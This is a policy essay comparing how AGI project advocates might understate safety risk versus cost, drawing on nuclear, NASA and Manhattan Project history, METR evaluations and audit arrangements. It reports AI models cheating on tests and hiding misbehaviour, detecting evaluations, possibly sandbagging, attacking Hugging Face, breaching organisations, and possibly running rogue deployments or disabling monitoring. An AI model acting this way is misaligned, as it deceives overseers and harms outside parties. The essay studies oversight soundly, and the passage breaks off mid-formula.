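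The world's power reactors have now run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five cores melted in the three best-known accidents: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the estimated rate. If the three at Fukushima count as one accident, because a single tsunami caused them all, the rate is one per 6,700 or so, three times the estimate.

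Even this comparison is rough. Rasmussen's team studied two American designs, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet one. The team's uncertainty range also reached about one meltdown in 3,300 reactor-years, so the actual record falls within it. Independent reviewers concluded in 1978 that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, but they couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

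Builders underestimated costs by a similar factor. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008, using Energy Department data, that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost on average about three times their original estimates. That figure excludes interest, so it omits part of the cost of delay.

Private utilities made most of the cost estimates, though, while the government paid for the accident estimate. Rasmussen's team also wasn't selling reactors. If independent analysts erred about as much as the builders did, the ordinary difficulty of forecasting could explain much of both errors.

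### Estimates that were too high, or about right

During the Apollo programme, NASA hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home. Haggai Cohen, a former NASA deputy chief engineer, told IEEE Spectrum two decades later that the answer was "less than 5 percent". According to Cohen, NASA's administrator feared the numbers could do "irreparable harm" if they became public, and he disbanded the effort.

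NASA then attempted seven landings and succeeded in six. Apollo 13 had to turn back after an oxygen tank exploded, but its crew survived. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, the probability of six or more successes would have been about one in ten million. NASA may have improved the spacecraft after the study, particularly after a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in 1967, but it's hard to believe the original figure was close to correct.

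A calculation of this kind can be too pessimistic when it multiplies many cautious assumptions. If a spacecraft has 1,000 essential parts, each with a 99.7 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them work is only about 5 per cent. If each part instead has a 99.99 per cent chance of working, the overall chance rises to about 90 per cent. Backup parts would improve the odds further.

Apollo shows that an official can deliberately conceal a risk estimate even when the estimate is too high. Cohen gives public opinion as the motive and doesn't suggest that the administrator had found a mistake in the calculation. The administrator's decision also led NASA to avoid numerical risk analysis for years, so it didn't collect the data it would have needed to do the analysis well.

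Jones goes further and calls this the fundamental cause of the Challenger accident, because NASA designed the shuttle without knowing how dangerous it would be. He may be right about the design. But NASA's managers didn't act on Teledyne's estimate of 1 in 100, which was available three years before Challenger's last flight, so a better estimate would have helped only if they had been willing to believe it.

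Manhattan Project physicists took a much worse danger seriously from the start. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Before the first test in July 1945, Hans Bethe and others calculated that the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a secret report dated 1946, but still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

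Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. Bethe disputed that anyone had calculated such a probability. Either way, the scientists investigated the danger even though they thought they were racing Germany. They also had a strong reason to check, because they would have died too if they had been wrong.

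Physicists with similar skills underestimated the power of a later bomb. They expected the Castle Bravo test, held in the Pacific in March 1954, to release energy equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute very little. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The bomb's designers had nothing to gain from predicting too small an explosion, so this was clearly an honest error about danger.

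### What can a few famous cases show?

The table compares the errors. Its cost figures for Apollo and the Manhattan Project come from the earlier comparison of first estimates with final bills.

| Project | Error in cost | Error in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, estimates from 1972 | 12 times too low | About 15 times too low |
| Shuttle, managers in the mid-1980s | No matching estimate | About 1,500 times too low |
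| American reactors | About 3 times too low | 3 to 5 times too low, from worldwide accidents |
| Apollo | 1.3 times too low, against the estimate of NASA's head | Far too high |
| Manhattan Project | 4 to 5 times too low | No sign of error about igniting the atmosphere |

In two of the four projects, the errors in cost and danger were about the same size. In the other two, people underestimated the cost but not the danger, at least where they tried to estimate it. Only the managers' figure from the 1980s would support a claim that state projects understate danger far more than cost, and there is no cost estimate from the same date and for the same purpose to compare it with.

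Four projects are too few to answer this question, and they weren't chosen at random. People remember the shuttle's risk estimates because Challenger exploded. Imagine 100 projects, each with a 1 in 100 risk of disaster that its managers report honestly. On average, one will end in disaster. A historian who studied only that project would find that its managers had called a disaster unlikely, and might accuse them of hiding the danger, even though their estimate was correct and the managers of the other 99 projects had made the same one.

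This objection is weaker for the shuttle than for a project that failed once. The shuttle flew 135 times, and engineers had estimated the risk at about 1 in 100 before either accident, so the case against the managers doesn't depend entirely on hindsight. The objection is stronger for Nevada, where critics can pick the most complacent sentence from a decade of official publications.

A fair test would start with projects chosen without knowing how they ended. Researchers would compare each project's first published estimates of cost and accidents with the outcome. They already have the data to compare costs for hundreds of roads and railways, but few of those projects probably published a numerical accident risk.

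There is stronger evidence that agencies deliberately withheld estimates than that they falsified them. The AEC chose not to publish Brookhaven's higher casualty figures, and, if Cohen remembered correctly, NASA's administrator suppressed the Apollo study. There are signs that the shuttle's sponsors chose the risk figure they wanted, but no document or testimony shows that they disbelieved it. The evidence on NASA's cost forecasts is similar. The agency had an obvious reason to predict hundreds of flights, and auditors warned that it was being optimistic, but nobody has produced a lower forecast that its managers privately thought was right.

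## Is safety risk easier to understate than money in an AGI project?

Safety risk is mostly easier to understate than money. Outsiders can roughly estimate an AGI project's cost from chip sales and satellite photographs, but they have no comparable way to check the official estimate of its danger. The difference is greatest for rare catastrophes and much smaller for everyday failures. It applies to the danger of a particular project, not to the danger of AI in general, which is probably better known than the project's cost.

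### Records, auditors and victims

Spending on chips, buildings and salaries leaves records whether or not a project succeeds. If Congress approved an AGI project at $100 billion and it cost $200 billion, the difference would show up in the government's accounts and in its suppliers' revenue. Records are less likely to show costs outside the project's budget, such as a hospital's longer wait for transformers when a DX rating gives an AI data centre's orders priority.

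If advocates understate a small risk of catastrophe, experience will usually not expose the error. Suppose they put the risk at 1 in 1,000 a year when it is really 1 in 100. The chance of avoiding disaster for ten years would be 99 per cent at their figure and 90 per cent at the true one. After ten years without disaster, an observer who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would still give the higher one a 48 per cent chance of being correct.

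Underestimates of frequent failures are easier to detect. If managers expect one minor security breach a year and have ten, they will discover their mistake within months. Minor failures may also be a warning of major ones, if the same faults cause both. But people don't always take the warning seriously. NASA's managers, for example, came to treat the damaged seals on the shuttle's boosters as normal.

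Spending also has more auditors than safety does. Inspectors general at federal agencies can demand records and investigate a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which Hastings-Woodhouse thinks could cover catastrophic AI risks. However, she doubts that the inspectors or GAO have the technical expertise to test how an AGI project manages those risks, and few people have experience in both AI and auditing. Congress could reduce this lack of expertise by funding specialist staff.

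Outsiders bear the consequences when advocates understate either costs or safety risks, since taxpayers cover overruns and the public suffers accidents. But other departments have a reason to challenge a rival's budget because they want the same money, as the Army and Navy did when the Air Force exaggerated the Soviet missile threat. They don't have the same reason to challenge safety claims, because no department loses funding when a project is dangerous. Americans also make up only about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if a US project caused a global disaster, most victims would have had no vote in the United States. The difference between money and safety is weakest for human extinction, which would kill the project's advocates too.

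### Can anyone measure the danger?

METR, an American nonprofit, runs the best-known tests of what AI systems can do on their own. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model that can carry out long tasks alone could do more damage if it acted against its operators, so a long time horizon is one sign of danger.

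METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the strongest AI models. When METR (2026) expanded its collection in January, it included 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but it had measured human times for only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the expanded collection as "nearly saturated", meaning that the strongest models were close to the limit of what it could measure. In May METR warned on its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that results above 16 hours are unreliable. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also "getting harder to measure".

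Test results can depend heavily on the evaluators' choices, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test. METR (2026) estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Other evidence persuaded it that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but someone who wanted a low or high number could have chosen between two estimates from the same test that differed 24-fold.

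Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p trials in a row without a failure. That is about 300 trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 100, and about 3 million to show that it is below 1 in a million.

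METR (2026) similarly estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length to measure a model's 99 per cent time horizon, the length of task it completes 99 per cent of the time. Almost none of those tasks could be faulty. If 2 per cent were impossible, even a perfect model would score 98 per cent, and its measured time horizon would be zero. Loss of control might also depend on circumstances that no laboratory can safely recreate, such as giving a powerful model real authority for the first time.

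Anthropic wrote in the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model could often distinguish evaluations from real use, even when it didn't say so (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). A model that behaves well in a test might therefore behave differently afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that models might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

A clean safety result is hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Contractors can hide costs from auditors, but auditors don't usually treat a lack of irregularities in the accounts as a bad sign.

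### What does "very low" mean?

In February 2026 Anthropic reported a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used its models, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it agreed because of its own tests and the model's record since release, and that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

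Anthropic's next report, in August, rated the catastrophic risk from automated research "low" for the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed with this rating, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers can't tell how much the risk rose between "very low" and "low". If "very low" meant 1 in 100,000 and "low" meant 1 in 1,000, it rose a hundredfold, but it might only have doubled. American intelligence agencies had this problem in 1951, when they wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

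Anthropic could reasonably reply that it has no sound way to calculate a probability, and that a made-up number would be worse than an honest description in words. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that there is no established method for forecasting AI catastrophes, and that experts and professional forecasters disagree enormously. But a company could give a range, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and explain what would raise or lower it. Unlike the word "low", a wide range would show Congress how little anyone knew.

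### How long does it take for outsiders to find out?

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face told the public about the attack on 16 July. OpenAI determined four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

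Anthropic took longer to report its own incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests it had set up incorrectly. The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

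These delays are short compared with the four and a half years between Edward Teller's first letter about the X-ray laser and the official report on the letter's accuracy. But both incidents had victims outside the company, who could investigate and speak publicly. If a model in a secret project disabled its own monitoring or copied itself to another computer in the same building, people outside would see no effects. The project's managers could fix the fault and count the fix as a success, or they could fail to discover the fault at all.

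Safety information also goes out of date faster than financial information. On 5 November, METR published its review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July, just over 16 weeks earlier. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* records that METR had by then already evaluated a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. An auditor who finds an overrun four months late can still save much of the money on a project that lasts years, but a danger reported that late may concern a model that the project has already replaced with a more capable one.

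### Is the cost better hidden than the danger?

One could object that AI's dangers are already well publicized. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (Mowshowitz) recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said publicly that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence. On 30 September, METR's president testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on "Rogue AI" (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

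By contrast, the public rarely hears what a state-led AGI project would cost. The commission gave no price in 2024, and tax credits, loan guarantees and priority orders would keep part of the cost out of the project's budget. Voters today are more likely to have heard that AI could kill everyone than that an AGI project could cost $700 billion. If understatement means leaving the public with too low a figure, cost may be more understated than safety risk.

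The objection is right about public awareness, but Congress would be voting on a specific project, not on AI in general. It would need an estimate of how much that project, with its particular safeguards and deadline, would change the risk. Hinton's figure can't provide this. A legislator who accepts it might oppose the project for adding to the danger, or support it because they believe the government would be more careful than private companies. None of the commission, Aschenbrenner or Belfield has published a probability of disaster for the project they propose.

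A missing cost estimate is also much easier to supply than a missing risk estimate. Berg and Ho have already estimated what a project could spend, and each year's spending could be compared with the budget. Nobody has estimated how dangerous a project would be, and several years without a disaster wouldn't be enough to tell.

### Which dangers do advocates leave out?

Advocates of a state-led AGI project readily mention the risk of theft, because it is an argument for state control. Some, like Aschenbrenner, also discuss accidents and loss of control at length, while others, like Kuiken, say little about them.

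Advocates tend to discuss concentration of power as a danger from someone else, such as a technology giant or the Chinese government. But a successful project would give unusual power to the officials who ran it. Barnett and Scher list "authoritarian power grabs" among the failures that an American project would have to avoid. The commission's recommendation includes no limits on who could use the finished system or for what.

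China's reaction seems to be the biggest omission from the official case. The commission, Helberg and Clayton all presented China as a rival that the United States must beat, but in the statements described earlier, none of them considered what China might do once it saw an American project under way. It might speed up its own work, cut back on safety or sabotage the American data centres. Aschenbrenner comes closer when he warns that a narrow lead would leave little time for safety.

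This pattern is convenient for advocates. They talk most about misuse, which the project would reduce if Barnett and Scher's ratings are right, and least about war and lasting authoritarian rule, which by the same ratings it would make more likely. Supporters might rate these dangers differently, but those who think the project would deter China could say so and explain why, and the commission did neither.

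Satellite images and chip sales wouldn't help outsiders estimate the risk of a power grab or a war. METR's tests wouldn't help either, because they measure what an AI system can do, while these risks would depend on what people do. The project could pass every technical test without anyone having measured its chance of starting a war.

### Would independent evaluators catch a low estimate?

Evaluators have found more as companies have given them better access. METR reviewed Anthropic's report in November after seeing a private version of the report and extensive other data. With that access, METR could say that the early-warning threshold might already have been crossed, which an outsider would have struggled to establish from the public report. Companies still kept some control over what METR could publish.

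In an earlier exercise covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't yet have made them hard to shut down (*Frontier Risk Report*, 2026). METR was frank about the exercise's limits, and disclosed that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions.

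In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's August report under older, stricter terms. The table compares the four arrangements.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Four-company exercise, February to March | Withdraw without explanation, or redact its own non-public information, but not veto the report |
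| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information |
| Anthropic's August report, misalignment section, October | Veto or redact the review |
| Anthropic's August report, automated research section, November | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

METR says that neither OpenAI's review in June nor Anthropic's in October changed its conclusions. Redactions did matter in a METR study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. It acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, so readers at least knew that something important was missing.

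METR takes no payment for its reviews of AI models, but it needs companies to give it access to the models and has accepted free use of them. A company that dislikes a review can refuse to take part in the next one. Losing one company would be a setback, but evaluators currently have others to work with. If a state-led project absorbed the leading laboratories, an evaluator who offended its managers might lose access to every advanced model.

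Safety checks could also come too late if they are tied to a model's public release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But an AGI project might never release its most powerful model, which could be dangerous as soon as staff began using it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for judging the risk of misaligned AI than tests of one model at release. A state-led project would need the same kind of assessment.

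### The White House accord and state laws

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim to" have the board committees meet by 31 January.

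These auditors could find errors that a company's own staff had missed or ignored. But the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies choose their own auditors, who report to the board committees and have no stated duty to tell the public. A board could learn that a risk estimate was too low while Congress kept relying on it.

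The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism either, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In the earlier model of detection, someone has to find an error and the advocate has to suffer for it. The accord mainly helps people find errors. It could also indirectly help make advocates suffer for them, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a company publicly promised independent audits and then interfered with them, the FTC would have something specific to investigate.

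State laws rely more on reporting. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for a report and, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

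Such deadlines would have shortened the gap between discovery and disclosure, but not the week OpenAI took to recognise that its own agents were involved in the Hugging Face attack. California also defines a critical safety incident narrowly, so a break-in that hurts nobody might not count. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

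As passed, California's law requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. If a state required a yearly audit and received the results directly, a low risk estimate would be harder to hide, but the state would still need auditors who could measure the risk.

### What would survive inside a classified project?

Few of these arrangements would apply unchanged to a state-led project. Its companies might still have boards and outside auditors, but the accord doesn't bind a government agency. States can't order a federal agency to open its files, and a state official without a security clearance couldn't read a classified test result. Evaluators could obtain clearances, but they might lose the right to say that the government had redacted their findings.

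Employees would also find it harder to speak out. Robinson could criticise OpenAI in public after he resigned, while someone who revealed classified information about an AGI project could go to prison. Federal law protects contractors who use approved channels to report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that employees might struggle to prove that an uncertain AI risk meets this standard. One proposal she cites would protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

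Secrecy would also make costs easier to understate, but not as much as safety risks. The US government publishes the total of its intelligence budget each year while keeping the details secret, and an AGI project could do the same. Chip makers would still report their sales, which could help outsiders estimate the project's spending, whereas the results of a safety test might exist only inside the project.

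Congress has already created independent safety oversight for one secret programme. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five experts to the board with Senate approval, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but doesn't have to accept them.

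A similar board could oversee an AGI project, though Congress would find it harder to decide who was qualified, because expertise in large-scale AI risk is much less established than expertise in nuclear safety. Congress could require the board to publish its own range for the chance of a catastrophe while keeping the technical reasons classified. The range might be very wide, but the project's managers couldn't replace it with a vague word like "low".

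## Do critics and safety-minded supporters have interests too, and how far should any interest count?

Everyone in this debate gains something by being believed, including people who want a state-led AGI project because they fear AI and people who oppose one. The first group has reason to make AI look dangerous, and many in the second have reason to make state control look worse than it would be. These incentives don't show that any of them is wrong, but they affect how much weight their claims deserve when nobody can check them.

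### Supporters who want state control because AI is dangerous

Some supporters think AGI is too dangerous to leave to competing companies, partly because more projects mean more chances for one to go wrong. Suppose five companies each build AGI, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one loses control is about 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single, equally safe project. The argument is weaker if all five companies rely on the same flawed safety method, because their failures would then tend to coincide.

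Belfield would eventually merge any remaining advanced AI projects into his proposed allied partnership, then seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that an allied project could be more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than a purely American one. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, goes further. In a work-in-progress note that includes a draft treaty, it tentatively concludes that an international AGI project is feasible and desirable.

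People who work on AI safety gain funding and influence when officials think the risk is high. A safety-focused project would also create jobs for them. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends risk monitors, a geopolitics division to plan for emergencies such as military threats and internal power grabs, and a programme to develop ways of verifying international agreements. A government that thought the risk was negligible would have little reason to hire them.

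But many people who work on AI safety chose the field because they already believed the risk was high. Their interest came after the belief, so it can't explain why they first held it, though it could make them slower to give it up. Those who support a state-led project also have an interest in making it look safe, since their argument fails if the state would be as careless as the companies.

### Public ownership

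In 2026 several writers called for public ownership of AI companies. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that developers founded both companies because they feared what corporations such as Google and Meta would do with AI, but that the market then turned both into corporations protecting their investors. (This Sanders is Nathan, not the senator.)

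Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half the stock of the largest AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) supports him and would go further. It argues that if technology executives are right about the devastation AI will bring to people's livelihoods, they can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. The more harm the executives predict, the stronger this argument becomes, so its supporters have a reason to accept the most alarming predictions uncritically. These predictions are about lost work, though, and someone could accept them all and still think humans are unlikely to lose control of AI.

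Owning half a company's shares is also different from directing it to build AGI, and it could give the government a new reason to play down risks. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, half the company would be worth $426 billion, so a safety rule that cut that value by a tenth would cost the public fund about $43 billion.

People with similar politics don't always agree about state control. In the same month, the same socialist magazine published *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), which describes AI as a weapon against workers, designed to cheapen their labour, and argues that a new owner would not change that.

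### One Western project or several?

Two weeks after the commission recommended an AGI project, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concluded that it was "very unclear" whether merging the West's efforts would make the world safer.

A merger would end most racing between Western companies, but companies also compete on safety. They have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Government regulation might reduce harmful racing without a merger.

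Combining American chips in one project might widen the US lead over China, which would leave more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it harder to pause when a pause mattered most.

The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder.

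Forethought's tentative best guess is that merging Western AGI projects into one would do more harm than good, and the deciding factor was concentration of power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the skills and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell access to its best models. Congress could impose checks and balances, but the project might ignore them once it became powerful enough.

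Forethought needs people to take the risks of advanced AI seriously, but it has no obvious stake in how many AGI projects there are. Its support for an international project suggests it isn't opposed to centralisation on principle.

### What would opponents lose?

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer makes a free-market case against both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI companies outright, and "soft" forms such as government stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that nobody knows in advance which products and companies will succeed, and that the way to find out is to let many firms try. Under government control, he says, officials would have to choose which firms and technologies to support. He also sees a threat to free speech, and would rather deal with AI's harms through broad taxes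 or general regulation.

Thierer's think tank, R Street, favours free markets and limited government. Evidence that private companies were about to cause a catastrophe would strengthen the case for state control, so he might be slow to accept it, or quick to assume that a government would do worse. But his point about officials picking winners doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, and readers can test it against the record of earlier government projects.

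AI companies have a more direct interest, since they could lose their independence to a state-led project. But some of the industry's loudest opponents of government control seem to object less when they are close to the government. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses technology investors of attacking President Biden's largely voluntary AI policies, then keeping quiet when President Trump proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies. One of them, Marc Andreessen, had just joined a Pentagon policy board. The investors may also have kept quiet because they thought a minority stake would do little harm, or because they were afraid to criticise the president.

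Techdirt cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI offered the government a 5 per cent stake, worth about $43 billion, to ease political pressure. A company might make that offer to build a closer relationship with the state, or to avoid giving up more later.

Companies that let anyone download their models have another reason to oppose a single project. A project that guarded its models from spies would be unlikely to publish them, and the government might stop companies from publishing theirs. These companies argue that outside researchers can inspect downloadable models, and that customers can use them without depending on one supplier.

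Rivalry with China leads Kuiken to call for a government project, but opponents of state control can also use it to argue for leaving companies alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has released many downloadable models, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Other critics fear the concentration of power. An article on Lawfare, an American site about law and national security, argues that democracy depends on spreading power widely, and that a secret, militarised project would concentrate it. It adds that the United States might lose an AGI race because China excels at building power stations and other huge infrastructure. This second argument is stronger if China looks formidable, so critics of an AGI project, like its advocates, can have a reason to exaggerate China's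 abilities.

### Could a dangerous project be safer than a race?

The advocates' best defence is that a state-led project could be dangerous and still be safer than an uncontrolled race between companies and countries. An opponent can't refute this by showing that the project might end in disaster, but the advocates need estimates of both dangers to establish it.

The result depends heavily on which alternative they choose. Suppose the project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure invented for illustration.

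| Alternative to the project | Chance of catastrophe | Effect of choosing the project |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled race | 20% | Reduces risk by 10 points |
| Several regulated companies | 8% | Increases risk by 2 points |
| Working international agreement | 4% | Increases risk by 6 points |

An advocate will naturally compare the project with the uncontrolled race, while an opponent will compare it with the international agreement. But countries might try and fail to reach an agreement. If failure led to the uncontrolled race, seeking an agreement would be safer than the project only if the chance of reaching one were above 62.5 per cent. An opponent who prefers an agreement therefore has to estimate that chance, just as an advocate has to estimate the project's danger.

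Small errors can also add up. If the project and its alternative both carried a 10 per cent risk, but an advocate estimated 8 per cent for the project and 13 per cent for the alternative, the project would appear to reduce risk by five percentage points.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead for safety assumes that China wouldn't go to war to stop the project, that the United States could then persuade or force China to accept American safety rules, and that American leaders would care enough about safety to slow down. If they weren't willing to slow down, the lead would provide no extra safety.

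In *AI 2040*, researchers at the AI Futures Project agree that choosing the lesser evil is usually right, but they won't campaign for a strategy that they think has a frighteningly high chance of ending in extinction or global dictatorship. They propose an international deal that would make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

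That is a reasonable way to decide what to campaign for, but Congress may have to vote on a project before any such deal is available. The group also acknowledges that everyone in AI policy wants to claim that their own plan will turn out well and their rivals' badly. It wrote its own plan as a detailed year-by-year story, partly so that critics could look for where it might fail.

### Would winning the race defeat its purpose?

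Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind a race also make it self-defeating. They focus on superintelligence rather than human-level AGI. Advocates of racing assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and draw out three dangers:

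- **War.** To be decisive, a superintelligence would have to overcome China's nuclear deterrent. China would then have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the project finished.
- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat the world's armed forces would be disastrous if its operators lost control of it. It would probably also have to improve very quickly to outrun its rivals, which would leave little time to make it safe.
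- **Concentration of power.** The few people who controlled the system could overpower the rest of the United States as well, including the democratic institutions that the project was supposed to defend.

The United States could avoid the risk of war if China didn't understand the threat, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. But if China didn't understand the threat, it wouldn't be racing. Hiding a project of this size would be very hard. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Better protection against spies wouldn't solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't keep up by stealing the technology.

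Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does too. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back then scores 10p on average, and racing scores 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so a country would need only a little trust in its rival.

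This result depends on the score of 2 for racing alone. If the score were 9, p would have to be above 50 per cent. If it were 12, racing would be better whatever the other country did, and the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks the United States could win without a war, control the system and remain a democracy would choose a much higher score than 2. The illustration reflects Katzke and Futerman's view of the dangers but isn't evidence for it.

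In one of their own examples, the United States chooses to build superintelligence despite the danger. It believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system, but that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent would reverse the choice.

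### Testing the premises

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examined how much states would have to fear a catastrophe before they stopped racing. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to finish first, but if it does, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C. A state will join its rival in pausing if:

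C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

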